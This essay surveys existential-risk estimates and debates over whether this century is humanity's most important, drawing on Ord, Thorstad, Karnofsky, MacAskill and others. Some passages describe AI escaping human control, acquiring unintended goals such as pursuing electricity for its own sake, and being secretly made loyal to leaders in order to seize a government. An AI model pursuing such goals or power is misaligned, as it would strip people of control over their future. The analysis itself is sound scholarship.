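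The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. For comparison, the paper uses President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. But 1962 was the most dangerous year on record, and averaged over the eighty years since 1945, the same risk is about 1 in 240,000 per year, which is above the limit for the genus *Homo* but below the other two. The figure of one war in a thousand is also an assumption, and Ord says there is no known way in which a war with present arsenals would lead to extinction. The missile crisis is therefore not enough to show that man-made risk overtook natural risk in 1945, and the case for a rise depends mostly on newer technologies.

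### What forecasters expect

Nobody can measure the risk from technologies that are still developing, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The largest exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. They recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in existential risk, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally joined mixed teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers also paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

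The table gives each group's median probability of extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. Either group could be more reliable. The superforecasters had better records, but they earned them on questions about the near future, where they could learn from their mistakes. The experts knew more about the subjects, but people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it.

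Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, which is some reason to raise their estimate of the extinction risk from AI. But the institute found in 2025 that participants' accuracy on near-term questions had little relation to their estimates of extinction risk.

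A smaller project in 2023 brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. When the organisers asked about a broader range of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. Most of the sceptics evidently thought advanced AI could be dangerous but expected it to take longer to arrive, which would put the dangerous period later.

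Newer estimates vary at least as much. In a passage published by the newsletter Faster, Please!, individual guesses about the risk from AI range from 0 to almost 100 per cent, and the mean forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus in February 2025 was a 9 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts about a much smaller disaster, a man-made epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Good safeguards in that case lowered the estimate to about 0.4 per cent.

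None of these figures is a measurement, and neither is their average. Still, even the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent by 2100 is about ten times the upper limit on natural risk, which is 1 in 870 per century. Unless nearly all of these people greatly overestimate the risk, extinction is more likely this century than in a typical century before 1945.

### Why high risk is not enough

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) uses a model of Ord's to argue that protecting humanity isn't necessarily more valuable now than at safer times, though it seems natural to conclude that it is.

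Suppose that each century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one, so getting through is worth v/r. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of getting through rises by fr. The gain is therefore

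fr × v/r = fv

and r has cancelled out. With Ord's risk of 1 in 6, getting through the century is worth six centuries, and halving the risk raises the chance of doing so by 1 in 12, which adds half a century's value. With a risk of 1 in 600, getting through is worth 600 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance by only 1 in 1,200. That also adds half a century. At a higher risk there is more danger to remove but less future to save.

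Now suppose the risk falls from 1 in 6 this century to 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, so an action that adds a 1 in 12 chance of surviving is worth about 830 centuries. That is well over a thousand times what the same action is worth if the risk doesn't fall, because humanity can expect to last much longer after this century.

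Half a century of everyone's life is an enormous amount of good, and Thorstad doesn't deny that it may be worth paying for. He disputes the claim that protection has *astronomical* value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. Assuming that each century is more valuable than the last raises the value of protection less than we might expect. If this century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, and the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 per century, halving this century's risk adds 3v. If every century is worth v, halving the risk in all of them adds 6v.

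Reducing extinction risk this century has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the gain, in centuries of value, from halving a 1-in-6 risk this century, calculated with Thorstad's formula.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8 | 83 | 833 |
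| 5 centuries | 4 | 40 | 402 |
| 10 centuries | 2 | 17 | 162 |
| 20 centuries | 0.7 | 3 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe. Four centuries with a 1 in 6 risk each would give roughly those odds, as long as there was almost no risk afterwards. If the later risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, halving this century's risk would add about 480 centuries to humanity's expected future. Ord's position is consistent, but it depends on the risk falling sharply after those four centuries.

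It also fits Parfit's claim about the next few centuries better than any claim about our own lifetimes. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 for four centuries, halving it in any one of them raises the chance of surviving all four by the same proportion, so the model gives no reason to prefer the first century to the fourth. People who reach the fourth will have a better opportunity than we do, since they will have only one dangerous century left to survive.

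Uncertainty makes Thorstad's position harder to defend. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay constant, should still value the halving at more than 80 centuries. To reduce that value to a few centuries, a critic must show that a steep, early fall is very unlikely, which is harder than showing that nobody has proved it will happen. But this reply is weaker if the chance of a fall is tiny. If the chance is one in a million, the future would have to be unimaginably safe to make up for it, and many people distrust arguments that rely on tiny chances of vast rewards.

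A future that safe is also a strong assumption. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, illustrates his point. With an extinction risk of 0.001 per cent every thousand years, humanity would have less than a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

### Space and wisdom

A fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 would cut the risk by a factor of almost 1,700. Thorstad thinks the usual reason for believing that risk is high now is also a reason to doubt such a fall. If new technology has made the world dangerous, we might expect the danger to grow as technology becomes more powerful.

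Sagan, like Parfit, expected the danger to fall once humans settled other planets. Doing so would protect humanity very well against asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates, natural disasters account for less than a thousandth of the total risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably attack a few colonists on Mars too, and terrorists who could spread a disease across one planet might well spread it to another.

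Colonies around other stars would be much safer, because even light would take years to travel between them. Thorstad objects that founding them would take many millennia. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about one chance in 9,000 of lasting another 5,000 years. Rendall (2024) replies to him in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, starting from the same worry that existential risks seem to be multiplying and that dealing with them one at a time won't be enough. Settling other stars might keep the risk low once something else had reduced it, but it would come too late to end a period as dangerous as the one Ord describes.

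Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan wrote that we had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how far it would reduce the risk. He gives the example of unity: a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, acting only for itself, considers a twentieth of the people that a united world would. Unity could therefore make safety at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far less than Ord needs for his argument.

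This calculation underestimates how much unity could reduce the risk. It includes only how much more a united world would care about safety, but part of the danger comes from rivalry between countries. Truly united countries would have no reason to aim nuclear weapons at each other, so the risk of war between them might fall far more than twentyfold. Thorstad makes a stronger objection when he asks why anyone should expect countries to unite.

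In his 2024 talk, Ord calls the goal "existential security", a state of the world in which existential risk is low and institutions keep it low. He imagines working towards it over decades through norms, then treaties, then stronger forms of government. He finds it encouraging that 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI in 2023 and that the United Nations has begun to treat existential risk as a priority. But he also says that he had expected countries to unite against an obvious common threat, and that during Covid they did so for a few months before returning to their old divisions.

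### Would richer societies buy safety?

The most developed argument that extinction risk will fall comes from economics. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. In the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner suggested that extinction risk might follow a similar curve, and that we could be living in a "time of perils" because we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

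In his model, the risk of extinction at a given time is proportional to

C^ε ÷ H^β

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If society moves enough workers and researchers into safety, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and the risk approaches zero. Humanity can then survive indefinitely, even though some risk always remains. For example, suppose the annual risk starts at 0.18 per cent, which would be about 1 in 6 per century if it stayed there, and halves every hundred years. The chance of ever going extinct is then only about 23 per cent.

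Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add a reason to want faster progress. Some dangers last as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, as when it has nuclear weapons but no good defence against them. Economists call these state risks. If such a level carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and society takes a century to move beyond it, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, society spends fifty years there and the risk is about 4.9 per cent. Stopping progress at that level would be the worst choice, because the danger would never end.

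Other dangers, called transition risks, come from trying something new, such as running a hazardous experiment for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that faster growth brings these risks forward without changing their total. But faster growth raises the total if doing twice as many experiments a year more than doubles the annual risk, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each one. The newsletter post *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes this passage and concludes that time itself becomes dangerous once there is any risk at all. That is true of state risks, but it ignores the exception. Trammell and Aschenbrenner more cautiously say that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

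The distinction matters a lot for Ord's estimates. Nuclear weapons are mainly a state risk, but the largest risk he estimates is from AI that escapes human control, and much of that danger comes from building such a system for the first time. Faster growth doesn't reduce this kind of risk and could increase it.

Thorstad considers the wealth argument one of the best available but raises several objections to the first version. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, but people who fear AI and engineered diseases blame technology. Moving workers into safety may also fail, because safety research can be dangerous. A country that learned to deflect asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord thinks this danger may be greater than that of a natural impact.

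The later versions largely answer the complaint about consumption, since the danger in them comes from technology. The asteroid example also doesn't apply to every kind of protection. Ord describes detecting new diseases in waste water and cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light, and nobody could easily turn these methods into weapons. They would also help against ordinary flu, so people have a reason to pay for them even if they never think about extinction. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, raises a more basic doubt. The reader suspects that the result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk quickly enough. Aschenbrenner admits that if returns to research diminish rapidly, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

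The hardest objection to answer is political. The model's optimistic result assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits whoever pays, so each would prefer that others pay, and future generations can't contribute at all. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, gave similar reasons why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on this safety. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the first version, adds that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest by their rivals.

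Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy has to fail quite badly before faster growth raises the total risk. This is a response to people who would rather slow growth down, but it doesn't show that the risk will fall soon. According to Thorstad's account of the first version, the risk might rise for several centuries before falling.

### Protective AI

The remaining reason to expect the risk to fall is that AI might manage the other dangers. It could develop vaccines and defences faster than people can, monitor laboratories, or help governments verify treaties. In the most extreme version, AI would place civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad attributes this version to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He sets the argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That leaves a large gap in his case, because this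 is the only one of these arguments under which the risk could plausibly fall by a factor of a thousand or more within a century or two.

The argument works only if advanced AI arrives fairly soon and people keep control of it, at least until they have made it safe. Someone who expects that has good reason to think the dangerous period will be short. But AI is also the largest source of risk in Ord's estimate, so the period would be short partly because AI could end it either by making people safe or by causing a catastrophe. An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also become a permanent tyranny, which is itself one of those catastrophes.

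## Could this century settle the far future?

A permanent tyranny, or any other arrangement that nobody could later undo, would settle humanity's future as surely as extinction would. If such an arrangement is likely to appear before 2100, people alive today may have some influence over the next million or billion years. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for this in a 2021 series of blog posts. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says he wrote the series because he could point people to plenty of reports but to no single place that set out the whole argument.

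### Karnofsky's argument

Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century* collects the posts in a document of more than 200 pages. They defend five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. People will probably build AI this century that can automate scientific and technological research.
2. That AI will make science and technology advance explosively.
3. Soon afterwards, digital people or AI systems with aims of their own will run the world, and humans as we know them will no longer be the main force in events.
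4. Whoever runs that world will be able to build a stable civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.
5. What people do this century can therefore affect what that civilisation is like.

The first claim is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky concentrates on one kind, which he calls PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He explains in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* that PASTA need not be a single system or think like a person. Companies might train some systems to write papers, others to design experiments and others to judge the results, until together they could do everything people now do in research.

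The second claim relies on Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which broke when families began to have fewer children. Karnofsky thinks AI could restore it, because a richer society could run more AI researchers. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human scientist, but a company can copy a program in moments. Some of the new ideas would also be ways to make AI researchers better or cheaper.

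The world could then become strange in two ways. Scientists might learn to simulate human minds on computers. Karnofsky calls these simulations digital people. He expects them to be as conscious as we are, and able to copy themselves and live at many times our speed. Or the AI systems might have acquired aims that nobody intended. He imagines a system whose successes in training coincide with increases in its electricity supply, since new technology and profits often bring more electricity. The system might come to pursue electricity for its own sake, and its designers might not notice until it was powerful.

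### How likely he thinks it is

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky puts the chance that AI of this kind arrives by 2100 at about two in three. If it does, he thinks there is at least an even chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he gives at least an even chance that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about one in three that AI arrives by 2100 and humans soon lose their leading role, and about one in six that their replacement can also create such a civilisation.

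These results correspond to two senses of "most important century". In the first, this century matters most for humanity, because it is our best chance to shape a world we will no longer run. In the second, it matters most for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because the values that take hold now will last for billions of years. Karnofsky puts the combined chance at "15-30%".

Faster progress in AI can raise these figures only so far. If we became certain that AI would automate research by 2100, his minimum estimates would rise from one in three to one in two, and from one in six to one in four. An early arrival might raise them a bit further by leaving more of the century for the later steps. Someone equally certain about AI who gives each later step a one in ten chance would get one in ten for the first sense and one in a hundred for the second. So it's possible to expect extremely capable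 AI within a decade and still doubt that this is the most important century.

The table compares his forecasts for AI with the main ones he drew on.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2021) | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Range he would find reasonable | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
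| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The survey and "biological anchors" figures come from a summary on Cold Takes. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, devised the biological anchors method, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by such brute force. He uses the method to rule out extreme forecasts, because it would be surprising if researchers still had not succeeded with that much computing power.

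Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, made the last forecast in the table without considering what AI can do. He used only how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Laplace's rule, the simplest for such cases, puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure. Counting from 1956, when the field began, gives a chance of about 18 per cent by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the same rule would have given an even chance of success in the first year. His own figures are lower, but they still give a one in five chance by 2100.

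Many forecasters have since predicted earlier dates. Cotra changed her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the typical respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For automating every occupation, however, the date was 2116. The two questions should have similar answers, so the researchers can't have had a very firm view. In a March 2022 email, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky said that specific arguments for a date after 2100 were close to nonexistent. That gives some support to his two-in-three estimate, though most people who doubt a technology will arrive never write down a date.

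### Is every view of the future wild?

Karnofsky was sceptical for years because it seemed much more likely that he had delusions of grandeur than that he lived at such a special time. He explains why he changed his mind in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He compares his view with two others that sound more sober and argues that they are just as strange.

On what he calls the conservative view, people will eventually settle the galaxy but won't start for 500 years, or even 100,000. The galaxy is more than 13 billion years old, and he estimates that a spacecraft as fast as existing ones would take about 1.4 billion years to reach its edge. On a chart of that whole period, nobody could distinguish a start this century from one in 100,000 years. Either way, we live at the beginning of the brief period in which an almost lifeless galaxy fills with life.

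The sceptical view is that neither humans nor their creations will ever spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many possible reasons, such as extinction, a lack of interest, or some obstacle to living on other planets for very long periods. He thinks it more likely than not that at least one of these reasons applies. But being nearly certain of this would require knowing a great deal about the limits of technology and the choices of distant generations, and he finds such certainty wild too.

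He would find our situation less odd if the galaxy were crowded or space travel looked impossible. But space travel looks feasible and nobody else seems to have done it, which is a form of the Fermi paradox. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, citing a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If so, the hardest steps towards a galactic civilisation may already be behind us.

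80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* applies the same reasoning to economic growth. Growth at today's rate can't last, so the present can't be typical. Either growth will fade, and we live in the one short period of rapid change before a long stagnation, or it will continue until our descendants use the energy of entire stars.

That seems right, but an unusual period isn't necessarily influential. The argument also covers far too long a period to single out this century. A hundred thousand years contains a thousand centuries, and all of them are equally "wild" on Karnofsky's chart.

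He gives less than an even chance that anyone from Earth ever spreads through the galaxy, but at least a one in six chance that this century produces something able to do so. He must therefore think that, if it ever happens, there is at least roughly a one in three chance that our century makes it possible. That estimate has to come from his forecasts about AI, because the emptiness of the galaxy and the age of the stars can't support it.

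### Can AI research speed itself up?

Karnofsky admits that the series has two weak points, and he thinks the more important one is how completely AI would have to automate research. If AI instantly does 80 per cent of the work on a project and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes five times as fast. If people do only 1 per cent, it goes a hundred times as fast. The remaining human work therefore matters more as automation advances. People can move to the tasks that AI does badly, but a drug trial that follows patients for two years will still take two years.

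His definition of PASTA makes this problem easy to miss. He defines it as AI that can automate all the human activities needed to "speed up" science and technology, but doesn't say by how much. A modest speed-up would meet the definition, while the second claim depends on an enormous one.

An explosion also requires each improvement in AI to make enough further improvement possible. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then one of 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total levels off at about 20 per cent. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the gains continue until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity. The second case isn't guaranteed, since new ideas may be getting harder to find.

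AI companies are the first place to look for such a loop, since they both build and use AI systems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to write programs and improve them by trial and error. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1 per cent. AI did help to improve itself in this case, but a 1 per cent gain is far too small to keep the process going.

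AI companies have since handed much more of their programming and research to AI, though outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures for how much. Those figures are good evidence that Karnofsky's first claim is becoming more plausible, but weaker evidence for the second, because a company might use AI to write nearly all its code and still have to wait for people to choose the problems, or for experiments to finish on scarce chips. We would need to know how much sooner each improvement leads to the next to tell whether the loop sustains itself.

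MacAskill argued in 2025 that even without such a loop, AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, companies can add more of it far more quickly than universities can train people. He thinks this could happen even if the computing power for training AI stopped growing. The last hundred years brought antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and the internet, and governments would have a tenth of the time to deal with changes on that scale. Still, a tenfold speed-up is less than the boundless growth that some economic models predict, and it would not necessarily produce digital people or a galactic civilisation by 2100.

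### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such forecasts rely too much on what happens in laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect the last two to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

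Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and courts to be especially cautious with AI, since mistakes there can ruin lives. They also warn against confusing the number of people who have tried a product with how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

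Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of a transformed economy by 2030, but it gives little reason to doubt Karnofsky's first two claims, which allow until 2100. A forty-year delay starting in 2025 would end in 2065. A company that builds AI can also use it for its own research without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky more fundamentally about the third claim. They expect people to remain in control and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. If so, AI could change daily life as much as electricity did and still leave each later generation free to make its own decisions. It is hard to say whether people will keep control. Competing companies have an incentive to let AI act with less supervision, which is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes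 to be profitable. That is plausible for small mistakes that customers notice at once, but less so for a system that works well for years before it does something catastrophic.

### How could anyone lock in the future?

Karnofsky's fourth claim depends on value lock-in, a state in which the values of whoever holds power at one time govern the future indefinitely. If each arrangement soon gave way to another, the future would still be open even if AI ran the world. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, though he thinks some kinds, such as permanent protection for human rights, might be good.

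Many rulers have wanted to settle the far future. China's First Emperor expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it fell within four years of his death. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. Religions have survived much longer than most states, but few of their founders would recognise everything their followers now believe.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers why past rulers failed to keep their societies from changing. They died, and their successors changed things. Each generation's values differed somewhat from the last's. No ruler could watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove all these causes. Digital rulers would not age, and a digital population would not need new generations. Whoever controlled the computers on which people lived could monitor everything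 those people did and program their world to reset if, say, a certain religion became popular.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They claim that AI as capable as humans would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution would have to preserve a record of its goals, carry them out faithfully, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

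Preserving the record is the easiest part. A computer can keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy of a given digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year. With three copies, the chance that most go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion. A few extra copies can therefore make errors very rare if the errors happen independently, but a design flaw or a treacherous administrator could still damage every copy at once.

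A perfect record of what an institution's founders wanted doesn't guarantee that it will be followed faithfully, because somebody has to interpret it. American judges have had the same constitutional text for more than two centuries and still disagree about what it requires. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could also preserve AI systems that understood its founders' intentions, and consult fresh copies whenever a new question arose. Unlike human judges, the copies would not drift from the founders' values over time. This works only if people can build AI that reliably does what its owners want. If they can't, humans won't be able to lock in their values, but an AI with different aims might lock in its own.

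The third task is to prevent disruption. Foreign attack and internal rebellion have ended many regimes. An institution would face neither if it controlled all the armies and police on Earth and its soldiers were machines that could not change sides.

All this makes long-lasting institutions more plausible, but lasting billions of years is far harder. To have an even chance of lasting for one billion years, an institution must keep its risk of failure below about 1 in 1.4 billion per year. We can't learn from history whether that is achievable. The papacy has lasted for nearly 2,000 years, but by the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for extinction, this shows only that its risk of ending is probably below about 1 in 870 per year. Even that estimate is too favourable, because we chose the papacy after seeing that it had survived. The case for lock-in over such periods therefore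 rests on arguments about how machines might work, which nobody can test yet. Still, a regime that lasted only 10,000 years would last longer than any in history.

### One winner or many

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. Robin Hanson emphasised this competition on his blog, Overcoming Bias, when he criticised Karnofsky's series. Even if a government completely controls its own people, another government may attack it, and that threat could force it to keep changing.

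Competition would end if one group became powerful enough to stop all the others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" and argued that the first project to build superintelligent AI might gain one. His reasoning depends on how quickly AI goes from human-level to far superior. Rivals can copy each step if this takes decades, but the leader may finish before they have properly begun if it takes days or weeks.

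Karnofsky writes that being first by a few months could amount to a lead of several centuries. If AI makes research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress at the old rate. For it to equal three centuries, research would have to go 600 times as fast. With the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill describes, it would equal only five years. The United States had a lead of about four years in nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and didn't use it to take over the world. This is only one case, the country had few bombs at first, and its leaders may not have wanted to. But it suggests that a short lead would not be enough unless research sped up by much more than tenfold.

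A group might also gain lasting power without beating every rival in the world. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways AI could help someone seize a government. For example, a company's leaders or a head of state might secretly make widely used AI systems loyal to them, while the systems appeared to serve everyone. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and many coups have failed because those people refused. AI that could replace them would remove that protection. But a dictator who controlled one country would still have foreign enemies.

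Karnofsky suggests two ways competition could end without a single winner. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody bothered to attack them. If competition continued, he thinks the result might still be predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings would take over most of the galaxy. Hanson, too, expected that nearly everyone would work nearly all the time, since the population would grow until people had to do so to survive.

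In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, where he works, MacAskill argues that actions other than preventing extinction can also have lasting effects. Many people accept that preventing extinction has permanent effects but expect the effects of everything else to "wash out" over long periods, so that improving a society's laws or values today would make no difference a million years from now. MacAskill disagrees because he expects several new causes of lasting influence to appear within our lifetimes. In his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, and widespread space settlement. He also expects the first beings that never die, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability of people to change their own minds permanently.

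This list makes his case less dependent on a single dictator or superintelligence. For example, if the first settlers of other stars can defend them easily, how countries divide up space could matter for as long as those settlements last, even if no government ever controls the whole Earth. But most of the events on the list become much more likely if AI speeds up research, and might not happen for centuries if it doesn't. MacAskill says he isn't very confident that these events will happen, only that they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

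### From powerful technology to the most important century

Even if AI transforms the world before 2100, a later century might matter more. People in 2300 could have far greater powers than we will, and could make decisions we can't imagine. To rule this out, Karnofsky needs either lock-in or some other reason to think our opportunity is the last.

His first sense offers such a reason, at least for humanity. Once digital people or AI systems run the world, ordinary humans may never again have much influence over it. But that makes this the most important century for us, not for everyone who will ever live. He compares our situation to that of chimpanzees, whose most important century may have been one in which humans began to emerge. This is a good claim, but weaker than the one most readers would take from his title.

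Karnofsky also never gives a measure of importance for comparing centuries. He defines his first sense by saying that the century is the most important "due to" the transition from human control, which puts part of his argument inside the definition. He adds that he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as "a wake-up call", and that the general idea of the series would still be importantly right if the title were false. This makes the series hard to criticise, because even if someone refuted the title by showing that a later century is likely to matter more, Karnofsky could reply that he cared mainly about something else.

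He has a fair point about some practical decisions. A government considering how to regulate AI doesn't need to know whether this century is the most important or the seventeenth most important, as long as the danger is real. But someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it for a later generation does need to compare centuries.

Karnofsky comes closest to measuring how pivotal a century is when he uses MacAskill's idea of influentialness. On the main page of his Cold Takes series, he explains that people alive now have a chance to affect huge numbers of future people "if we can make sense of the situation" well enough to act. He also argues that this century offers better opportunities than earlier ones, because what people did in 1700 affected the rise of AI in ways that were chaotic and impossible to predict. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an earlier century mattered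 more. But by the same reasoning, people in the 2080s would have more influence than we do if the AI transition came in 2090.

Karnofsky argues that this century could matter most whichever of three futures it leads to. In one, governments lock in whatever they like. In another, competition produces a predictable galaxy of hard-working strivers. In the third, societies stay free and nobody can foresee what they will do. He thinks that even if the third future contains many momentous events, establishing it may have mattered more than any of them, because either of the other two could have happened instead.

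This conflicts with his argument that a free society has ever more chances to become locked in, whereas a locked-in society may never become free again. Suppose a free society has a 1 per cent chance of locking itself in each century. It will almost certainly do so within 500 centuries (the chance is about 99.3 per cent), but probably not in the first. If freedom is so easy to lose, establishing it now doesn't settle the far future, because people in the distant future will face the same decision again. It would do so only if people also made freedom permanent, which would itself be a kind of lock-in.

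Karnofsky answers that a century may soon contain far more history than it used to. If digital people think a thousand times faster than we do, they will live through a thousand years of history in one of our years, and there could be time for hundreds of chances at lock-in before 2100. He imagines a digital person in 2080 who claims to live in the most important decade, and later ones who claim to live in the most important day, and says they could all be right. That is possible only if the day falls within the decade and the decade within this century. If digital people arrive in 2110, the same argument makes the twenty-second century the most important.

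## How unlikely is it that we live at the most influential time?

Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky all argue from what people may soon be able to build or destroy, while MacAskill's main argument against the hinge hypothesis is based on how many people there may be. If humanity lasts for a very long time, almost everyone who ever lives will live after us, and only a tiny fraction of all people can be among the most influential. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were in that fraction.

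### A trillion trillion people

The argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who ever live. If there are n people and m of them have some property, your prior for having it should be m/n. In MacAskill's example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so the chance that a Scot you know nothing about is among the 100 funniest is 1 in 54,000. The rule seems right in cases like this, and MacAskill says most people who study such reasoning accept some version of it.

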